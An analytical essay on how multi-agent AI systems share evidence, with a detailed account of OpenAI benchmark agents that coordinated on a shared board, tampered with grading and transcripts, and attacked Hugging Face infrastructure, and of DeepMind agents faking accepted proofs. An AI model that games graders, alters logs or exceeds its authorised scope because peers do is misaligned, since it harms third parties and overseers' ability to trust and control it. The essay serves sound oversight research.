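Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, give an example in which agents lose evidence by exchanging only the actions they favour. Three signs, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Alice sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. The probability that "yes" is the right action is

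$$p = 0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3.$$

Alice speaks first, then Bob, then Alice again. Terms that contain an unseen sign average to zero, so if *b*₁ is +1, Alice starts at 0.70. Bob can infer *b*₁ from her number, and adds the second term. Alice can then infer *b*₂ from his number, and adds the third.

| *b*₂ | *b*₃ | Alice's first report | Bob's report | Alice's second report | Best action | Result of exchanging actions |
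|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| +1 | −1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| −1 | +1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | No | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |

If *b*₁ is −1, each probability becomes 1 minus the one shown and each action is reversed.

When the agents exchange only actions, Alice sends "yes". Bob reaches a probability of 0.85 or 0.55 and sends "yes" in both cases, so Alice learns nothing about *b*₂ and sends "yes" again. In the third row, which covers a quarter of all cases, the full evidence favours "no". The agents never disagree, so someone reading a log of their messages would see no sign of a problem.

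Overall, the agents choose correctly 72.5% of the time with probabilities and 70% with actions. The gap is small because the better action in that quarter of cases is right only 55% of the time. It would matter more if errors in the third row had serious consequences.

### Overconfidence and deference

The example assumes that everyone reports honestly and exactly. Shi and colleagues model two departures from this. If *p*ₖ is the probability that the evidence supports in round *k*, the agent reports

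$$\hat{p}_k = \tfrac12 + c\,(p_k - \tfrac12) + \lambda\,(p_{k-1} - \tfrac12).$$

The number *c* measures confidence. An agent exaggerates its confidence if *c* is above 1 and understates it if *c* is below 1. The number λ measures deference to the previous speaker. It is how much the agent adds that speaker's report again after already taking it into account in *p*ₖ. An accurate reporter has *c* = 1 and λ = 0.

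In the third row, if Bob has *c* = 0.8 and λ = 1, he should report 0.55, but he reports 0.5 + 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.74. Alice knows that an accurate Bob could send only 0.85 or 0.55. If she picks the nearer number, 0.85, she decodes *b*₂ wrongly. She then reports 0.95 when the evidence supports 0.45, and her only mistake is trusting Bob's number.

A program can correct this using past cases with known outcomes. When Alice reported 0.70 and Bob reported 0.74, "yes" was right 55% of the time, so the program can replace his 0.74 with 0.55 before she reads it. Shi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a correction based on the current report and the one before it recovers the exact probability for any positive *c* and any λ. They also trained small models to solve mazes and then distorted them in both ways. The correction recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

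### Probabilities in words: the maze experiments

The researchers then tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini on six-by-six mazes with a single correct path. Two copies of a model each saw half the cells, exchanged messages for four rounds before every move, and lost after one wrong move. Each copy sent either the move it favoured or a probability for each of the four directions.

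Three of the models did the same or worse when they put probabilities into words than when they proposed moves, while GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better. The researchers then fitted a correction on 100 other mazes and applied it to each report before the partner saw it. On 30 test mazes, with 10 attempts at each, the correction at least doubled every model's success rate after four rounds compared with uncorrected probabilities.

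Much of that gain may have little to do with how the agents understood each other. The mazes ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time, and a correction could succeed by discounting reports that favoured up or left. Shi and colleagues checked this with a crude rule that replaced any such report with even odds on down and right. The rule did about as well as the fitted correction for GPT-5.4-nano, but slightly worse for GPT-5 after several rounds.

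Instead of asking an agent for a probability, one can sample ten answers and send the proportions. This worked as well as the correction for GPT-4.1-mini, but no better than a probability in words for GPT-5.4-nano. Passing on each agent's full response, including its reasoning, worked worst, with success close to zero for both models tested. GPT-5.4-nano solved over 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map, and its instructions in this test allowed it to send anything, including its half of the map.

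### Counting the same evidence twice

A receiver that mistakes a copied report for an independent one counts the same evidence twice. With a prior of 0.1, two independent "hold" messages support a probability of 0.64, but a message and its copy support only 0.31. The threshold for stopping the pump is 0.4, so this mistake would change whether the receiver stops it.

This error shows up in a calibration test. If all the second messages were copies, only 31% of the pumps that the receiver put at 0.64 would turn out faulty. If half were copies and the receiver couldn't tell which, the figure would be 40%, exactly on the threshold. (It isn't midway between 31% and 64% because a copy always matches the original, so copies make up more than half of the cases with two "holds".)

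Evidence can also return to the agent that sent it. Suppose A has heard one "hold" and reports 0.31 to B, which has the same prior and no evidence of its own. B adopts 0.31 and reports it back. If A treats this report as new evidence, A moves to 0.64, and after another exchange of the same kind to 0.88. Sensor-network engineers call this *data incest*. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) derives a way to remove it, which requires knowing who communicated with whom.

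*Diffusion as Prior Construction*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a method for agents that don't know how their information overlaps. Each agent mixes the others' beliefs with its own, uses the result as its prior, and then updates on its own observation. The paper reports that agents agree more closely without losing accuracy. The simplest way to mix beliefs is to average them. Two agents at 0.31 will stay at 0.31 however often they average. That is correct if both heard the same "hold", but if they heard independent ones, they should have reached 0.64, and averaging loses half the evidence.

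Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method that sees only the reports can in general tell copies from independent confirmation, because identical reports can call for different conclusions. He then ran tests with more than 20,000 calls to a language model, which wrote reports on synthetic documents. As the number of reports on one source rose from 1 to 32, a method that treated them as independent became so overconfident that the share of its ranges containing the true value fell from 94.0% to 26.3%. Bara also tried grouping similar reports. Changing the wording and presentation shifted the average number of groups by 1.425, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources shifted it by only 0.040. The provenance records described earlier are therefore hard to replace with a filter for similar text.

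Telling the receiver to count each source once is exactly right only when the reports from each source are copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this instruction on 2,976 artificial cases for which they could compute the exact posterior. Two sources each sent three reports, and each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how closely the reports from one source depended on each other. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports when their errors were unrelated, 1.70 when the correlation was 0.3, 1.27 when it was 0.6, and one when they were copies.

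When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly, but their average squared distance from the exact answer rose by 0.044. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of 744 cases, yet its average squared distance fell by 0.014. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse by 0.030 when the errors were unrelated and better by 0.030 when the reports were copies. An auditor who checked only whether the models obeyed would have ranked them badly. A better check is to run past cases with and without the instruction and compare the squared errors, measured against what actually happened.

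### Why agreement is weak evidence of truth

Agents with separate sources can still share errors, because they run on the same model or on models with similar training. Bara measured a correlation of 0.719 between the errors that the model made when it read the same document repeatedly. If errors are normally distributed with equal spread and correlation ρ, *k* reports are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

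independent ones. By this formula, 32 readings with Bara's correlation are worth about 1.4.

Models from different companies tend to make the same errors, so using several of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At these correlations, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people about 1.9 to 2.5. More accurate models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that their errors are more closely correlated. In one of its datasets, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87%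 of the questions that both got wrong.

Majority voting is less accurate when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right on 99.6% of yes-or-no questions.

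When two agents that are each right 80% of the time agree on the answer to a yes-or-no question, the chance that they are right depends on how correlated their errors are. If the errors are independent, the chance is 94%. If the correlation is 0.77, it is 82%, so the second agent's agreement adds almost no evidence.

Disagreement between agents is equally weak evidence that either of them reasoned badly. Two calibrated agents whose separate inspections support different conclusions should report different probabilities, such as 0.8 and 0.2, until they exchange reports.

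### Agents that fail to agree when nothing is at stake

Language-model agents can also fail to agree for reasons unrelated to evidence. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random starting number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one number. The agents had no reason to prefer any number over another. In each round, every agent sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success only if all the honest agents held the same number and that number was one of their starting numbers.

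In 600 runs without any adversary, the groups succeeded 41.6% of the time. The success rate was 67.4% for the larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Just mentioning in the prompt that hostile agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Most of the groups that failed ran out of time. Adding real adversaries made this more common but rarely led a group to settle on an invalid result.

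Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and a growing number of adversaries. The groups often failed to agree, even with few enough adversaries that some procedure guarantees agreement according to classical theory. Agreement rose to about 100% when a program deleted the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them, removing as many from each end as there were adversaries. However, the adversaries had instructions to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and an adversary that stayed within the range of honest proposals might get past it.

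The largest of these models has only 14 billion parameters, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The filter is also better suited to a game without a right answer than to a question that has one. If four agents put the probability of a fault at 0.3 and a fifth, which saw the seal burst, puts it at 0.99, the filter would produce agreement by deleting the best-informed report.

### How many outcomes a test needs

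The conversation-calibration guarantee is expensive in data. Collina and colleagues show how to convert any model into a conversation-calibrated one, and the number of days that suffices is on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^6\delta^3}.$$

If both are 0.1, that comes to a billion, before multiplying by any constant factor. The figure is so large because the guarantee has to hold no matter how the cases arise.

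An auditor checking an agent on ordinary records needs about 250 outcomes to establish, within five percentage points, how often its reports of 0.8 come true. Checking cross-calibration requires a similar number for each combination of the previous report and the current one. If reports are sorted into three bands, there are nine combinations, and the auditor needs over 2,000 outcomes if they are evenly spread. With ten bands, the number is about 25,000. Shi and colleagues sorted each of four probabilities into ten bands and had only the moves from 30 mazes, so most of their combinations can have held only a few cases. Their results are better evidence that calibration improved than of how much it improved.

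The outcomes also have to be representative. If engineers open only the pumps that the receiver stopped, the records will have no outcomes for pumps it gave a probability below 0.4, except those that broke down.

A receiver's probabilities can stop being reliable when the task changes. A receiver that reports 0.31 after "hold" is calibrated at a plant where one pump in ten is faulty. If the company moves it to a plant where half are faulty, 80% of the pumps with a "hold" are faulty and the same report is far too low, although neither the agent nor the message has changed. A correction fitted at the first plant would not change the 0.31. Similarly, the maze correction would probably do harm in mazes that ran from the bottom right to the top left.

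Collina and colleagues' method avoids this by continuing to learn from each day's outcome, but it needs the outcomes promptly. An auditor using a fixed correction should refit it on cases from the new task, and also whenever the model or prompt changes. Until outcomes from the new task are available, the auditor should report the old calibration record as a description of how the agent performed on the old task.

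## A real audit of what about 1,200 agents told each other

The pump examples so far were invented, and most of the experiments were small. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and left behind a very large record of what they had told each other. OpenAI gave that record to two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The three published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their evidence is good enough to trace two of the agents' conclusions from source to action, though they didn't set out to audit inferences.

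OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated. Many had hopeless tasks, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. From 8 July, about 1,200 agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared software repository. By the end of 13 July, they had sent over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

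### A false belief about the scorer

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it, but they believed that the automated scorer would also read the transcript of each run and disqualify any agent that had not obtained the flag through the specified weakness. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not turned on any such check, and a generated flag would have earned a perfect score.

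The belief had a reasonable basis. The task instructions warned that other approaches would fail, and the agents had read about a scorer that reads transcripts in the paper that describes ExploitGym. But the paper's text would have been the same whether or not OpenAI used the check. To conclude that OpenAI used it, an agent had to assume that operators run benchmarks as published. That assumption is a prior, and the agents couldn't strengthen it by repeating the conclusion to each other, because they had all read the same paper.

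They did repeat it. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and a message saying that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", the board's term for a scorer that checks how an agent got its flag. The newcomer's reasoning gives some idea of how it treated the notes, because on a different point, whether anyone had already inspected a certain piece of source code, it took the founder's word and decided not to check. It then became one of the board's main coordinators and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it.

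The belief also spread through the board's vocabulary. Agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen their own generated flag, because they expected the scorer to find the flag's first appearance in the transcript. Some warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. Newcomers who learned the word also picked up the assumption, without any sign that it came from a paper.

Much of what the agents did makes sense only if they held this belief:

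- They had flags that would have scored, yet they kept working for days. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most activity on the board went into replacing the targets, altering transcripts or tampering with the grading.
- Many reasoned that they should avoid seeing the generated flag for their own task.
- Some "poisoned" agents gave up their own runs for risky experiments that might help the others. One that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That follows from the premise, but the premise was false.
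- They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, a model that read their transcripts found this motive in 97.

A scorer that read the full transcript would also see the reasoning in which the agents planned to cheat, but the agents showed no interest in hiding that reasoning. One of them wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" It is therefore better to attribute a narrower belief to the agents, that the scorer would read their actions but not their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why.

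One agent had prepared a script that might interfere with the scoring, and it estimated the odds before deciding whether to use it. It first put the chance that its generated flag was correct at over 90%, and the risk that the script would spoil its run at over 10%. It then revised these figures, giving the script less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of doing harm. Both pairs of figures favour dropping the script, and the agent deleted it minutes before submitting. Auditors rarely find a belief recorded during a live run alongside the decision that depended on it.

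The most direct test of the belief would be to check what agents did when they had to submit, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine this carefully. A large share of the agents, including the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process killed them. As a result, many never reached the point of submitting.

The belief may have lasted because the agents got no feedback on it. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted, and submitting ended the run, so no agent could report its score. Some agents left scripts behind to report on the scorer. The most successful script sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but this apparently did not change any agent's mind. The agents were quick to drop other theories. When some of their containers (the isolated environments they ran in) reset without warning,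 an early theory on the board blamed memory errors, but it lost support after other agents reported resets without heavy memory use.

### What agents concluded about their peers

After the board's founder made its first request for help, other agents found the board and began to post. The founder soon concluded that many agents had independently discovered messaging at the same time and formed a "collective", but they had apparently got the idea from the founder.

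More seriously, agents seem to have treated other agents' attacks on Hugging Face as a reason to take part themselves. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined in. They did not think they had permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," and Wijk and colleagues found no agent in the transcripts they checked that thought the attack was an intended part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

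An agent that saw its peers carrying out the attack could infer that they expected to gain something or were following someone else. Their behavior was no evidence that OpenAI or Hugging Face would have agreed to it. It was also weak evidence that the attack would work, because nearly all the peers ran on the same model and read the same board.

Some agents treated silence as permission. On the board, agents posted "hold" to tell others to wait and "veto" to block a proposal. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that nobody had posted a "hold" and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. The silence meant at most that no agent had objected. Another agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. If an agent that objected had a 5% chance of reading the proposal and answering in time, silence would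 be 95% as likely with an objector as without one, so the proposer could infer almost nothing from it.

A few agents drew the opposite conclusion about their peers. One inferred that another agent had uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, perhaps to reach hidden transcripts. It called this malicious activity and decided not to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked on the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. A peer vetoed this as social engineering, and the third agent complied. Judging by its handle, the objector was the agent that had found the stolen Hugging Face credentials, so even a leading attacker did not think everything was allowed.

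It is less certain that beliefs about peers explain why the others joined. The model that read the 100 transcripts could attribute several motives to each agent, and it found a wish to help peers in 21 and a direct assignment in 25. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. An agent with that training might treat a request on the board as an instruction and join without concluding anything about its peers. The quotations aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because an agent may write "peers doing it" to justify a choice it would have made anyway.

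### How the investigators reconstructed the exchange

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

The investigators first received about 285 transcripts, mainly from a search for signs of intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that this set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set came from a search for any contact with the board. To check its completeness, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had a model look for each message's author in the transcripts. The model identified a likely author for 99 and the exact action that posted the message for 93. Because some transcripts had gaps, the investigators estimated that the set covered a little over 90%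 of the board's activity. Any auditor with a message log and a set of transcripts can run the same check.

To establish which agents had read which messages, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every context window and picked out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. A message counted as read only if the agent did something with it. Matching the two lists linked senders to receivers and showed what each message meant in context, which was necessary because many messages make little sense alone. The founder's first message asked for ideas about a task with "no consumer", and other agents seemed to understand it immediately, possibly because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The investigators had more trouble and at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was part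 of an agent's name.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, assuming a steady pace between those moments. When they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tended to cluster, and where they were sparse the worst error was about nine hours. These errors matter most for claims that one agent influenced another. A transcript normally shows whether its agent read a message before acting, but putting two agents' actions in order depends on the estimates.

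### What the altered transcripts mean for the evidence

Agents had altered at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, so some recorded actions do not match what happened. The investigators found only alterations that were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones, and their search missed at least one case they knew of.

The alterations do more damage to a study of what agents did than to a study of what they inferred. According to Wijk and colleagues, they did not let an agent read anything that its transcript didn't also show, so the text it reasoned from should be intact. A search also found no agents that planned to falsify their written reasoning to deceive the scorer. But an auditor who compares a belief with an action in these transcripts should look for other evidence of the action, such as a message on the board or a record kept by another system.

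The container resets caused a different kind of gap. A reset erased the latest part of an agent's transcript and returned its memory to an earlier point, but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages it did not remember sending. The shortened transcript is the better guide to what the agent knew after the reset, although it is an incomplete record of what the agent had done.

### How reliable the model that read the transcripts was

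GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check. It was also one of the models in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They did catch ordinary errors. In one analysis it missed a large amount of data, and in another it reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.

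A subtler problem was that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The model's first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. In a second, the model suggested that the behaviour might be less concerning because other agents on the board had approved it. This is a serious fault in an audit of inferences, because the auditor is trying to judge whether the board's approval justified anything.

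In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on this kind of work, using agent transcripts that people had already labelled for misbehaviour. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all the cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of the cases in which an agent hid its abilities. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not for finding nearly every instance.

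For example, suppose 91 of 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contain some behaviour, and a model catches 80% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags about 73 real cases and 60 false ones, so nearly half its flags are wrong, and it misses 18 real cases. The auditor can still recover the overall rate from the 10.2% of transcripts the model flagged. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.75, the difference between the 80% and 5% rates, gives 7%.

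This works only if the error rates are known for similar transcripts, and nobody has measured them for the Hugging Face case. Hall and Thompson did not test GPT-5.6 Sol, and their labels record misbehaviour, which is probably easier to recognise than what an agent concluded from a message. They have only begun to study whether a model fairly judges other models from its own company.

### Which steps of an audit the investigation covered

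| Step | What Wijk and colleagues did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| State the question | Agreed seven questions with OpenAI, including what the agents' reasoning was | Questions about particular beliefs at particular moments |
| Secure the record | Obtained the board and the transcripts, and tested how complete they were | Direct access to OpenAI's systems, and the parts lost to resets |
| Compute permitted inferences | Traced the scorer belief to the benchmark's paper | Any calculation of what individual messages supported |
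| Measure actual inferences | Read the agents' written reasoning | Questions put to copies, and probes of internal activity |
| Test against behaviour | Compared the reasoning with what agents went on to do | Replays with edited messages |
| Locate the failure | Established that the scorer belief was false and followed its spread | A test of whether agents would have held it without the board |

Most of the gaps exist because the investigators could not run HPIM, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 5% of the attackers ran on, but they report no replays with that model either. Replays could have tested both beliefs. To test the first belief, an auditor would remove "STRICT_CAUSAL" from a newcomer's context, or add proof that the scorer checked only the flag, and see whether the agent submitted. To test the second, the auditor would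 remove the signs that others had joined the attack.

### DeepMind's agents and the warning they stopped believing

The agents in a September 2026 Google DeepMind study also had to guess whether a grader would catch them cheating. The study, by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, is called *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to the technology site tbreak, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 formal mathematics problems. They could use a public board, private messages and a library that stored every proof the grader accepted. They were warned in their instructions that the system would detect any cheating and give no credit for it.

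The agents solved 37 problems honestly in about an hour. Then one agent found a way to get fake proofs accepted, and the agents got proofs of the remaining 34 problems accepted in 27 minutes. One agent had at first taken the prompt's warning seriously, but when it saw in the library that its peers' fake proofs had been accepted, it wrote that the prompt "now appears to be a bluff".

OpenAI's agents kept believing in a check that did not exist, while some of DeepMind's stopped believing in one, probably because the library showed which submissions had passed. Still, these DeepMind agents inferred more than the evidence supported. The accepted fakes proved that the automatic grader had missed them, but the library would have looked the same if DeepMind had planned to withdraw the credit later.

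Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that 9% of DeepMind's agents cheated readily, 5% cheated after hesitating, 24% refused and raised the alarm, and 62% never noticed the cheating. So of the 38 agents that knew about it, 24 opposed it. At OpenAI, over 90% of the agents joined the attack. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did. The comparison is loose because the models and the offences were different. DeepMind's agents also had an official channel for complaints, though nobody was monitoring it during the run, while some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they had no way to report what they saw.

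One of the objectors concluded that DeepMind had planted the unsolved problems to test whether agents would cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* calls this guess correct, but also reports that the researchers had only wanted to see how the agents collaborated. The agent was apparently mistaken about why the problems were there, although it was right to refuse.
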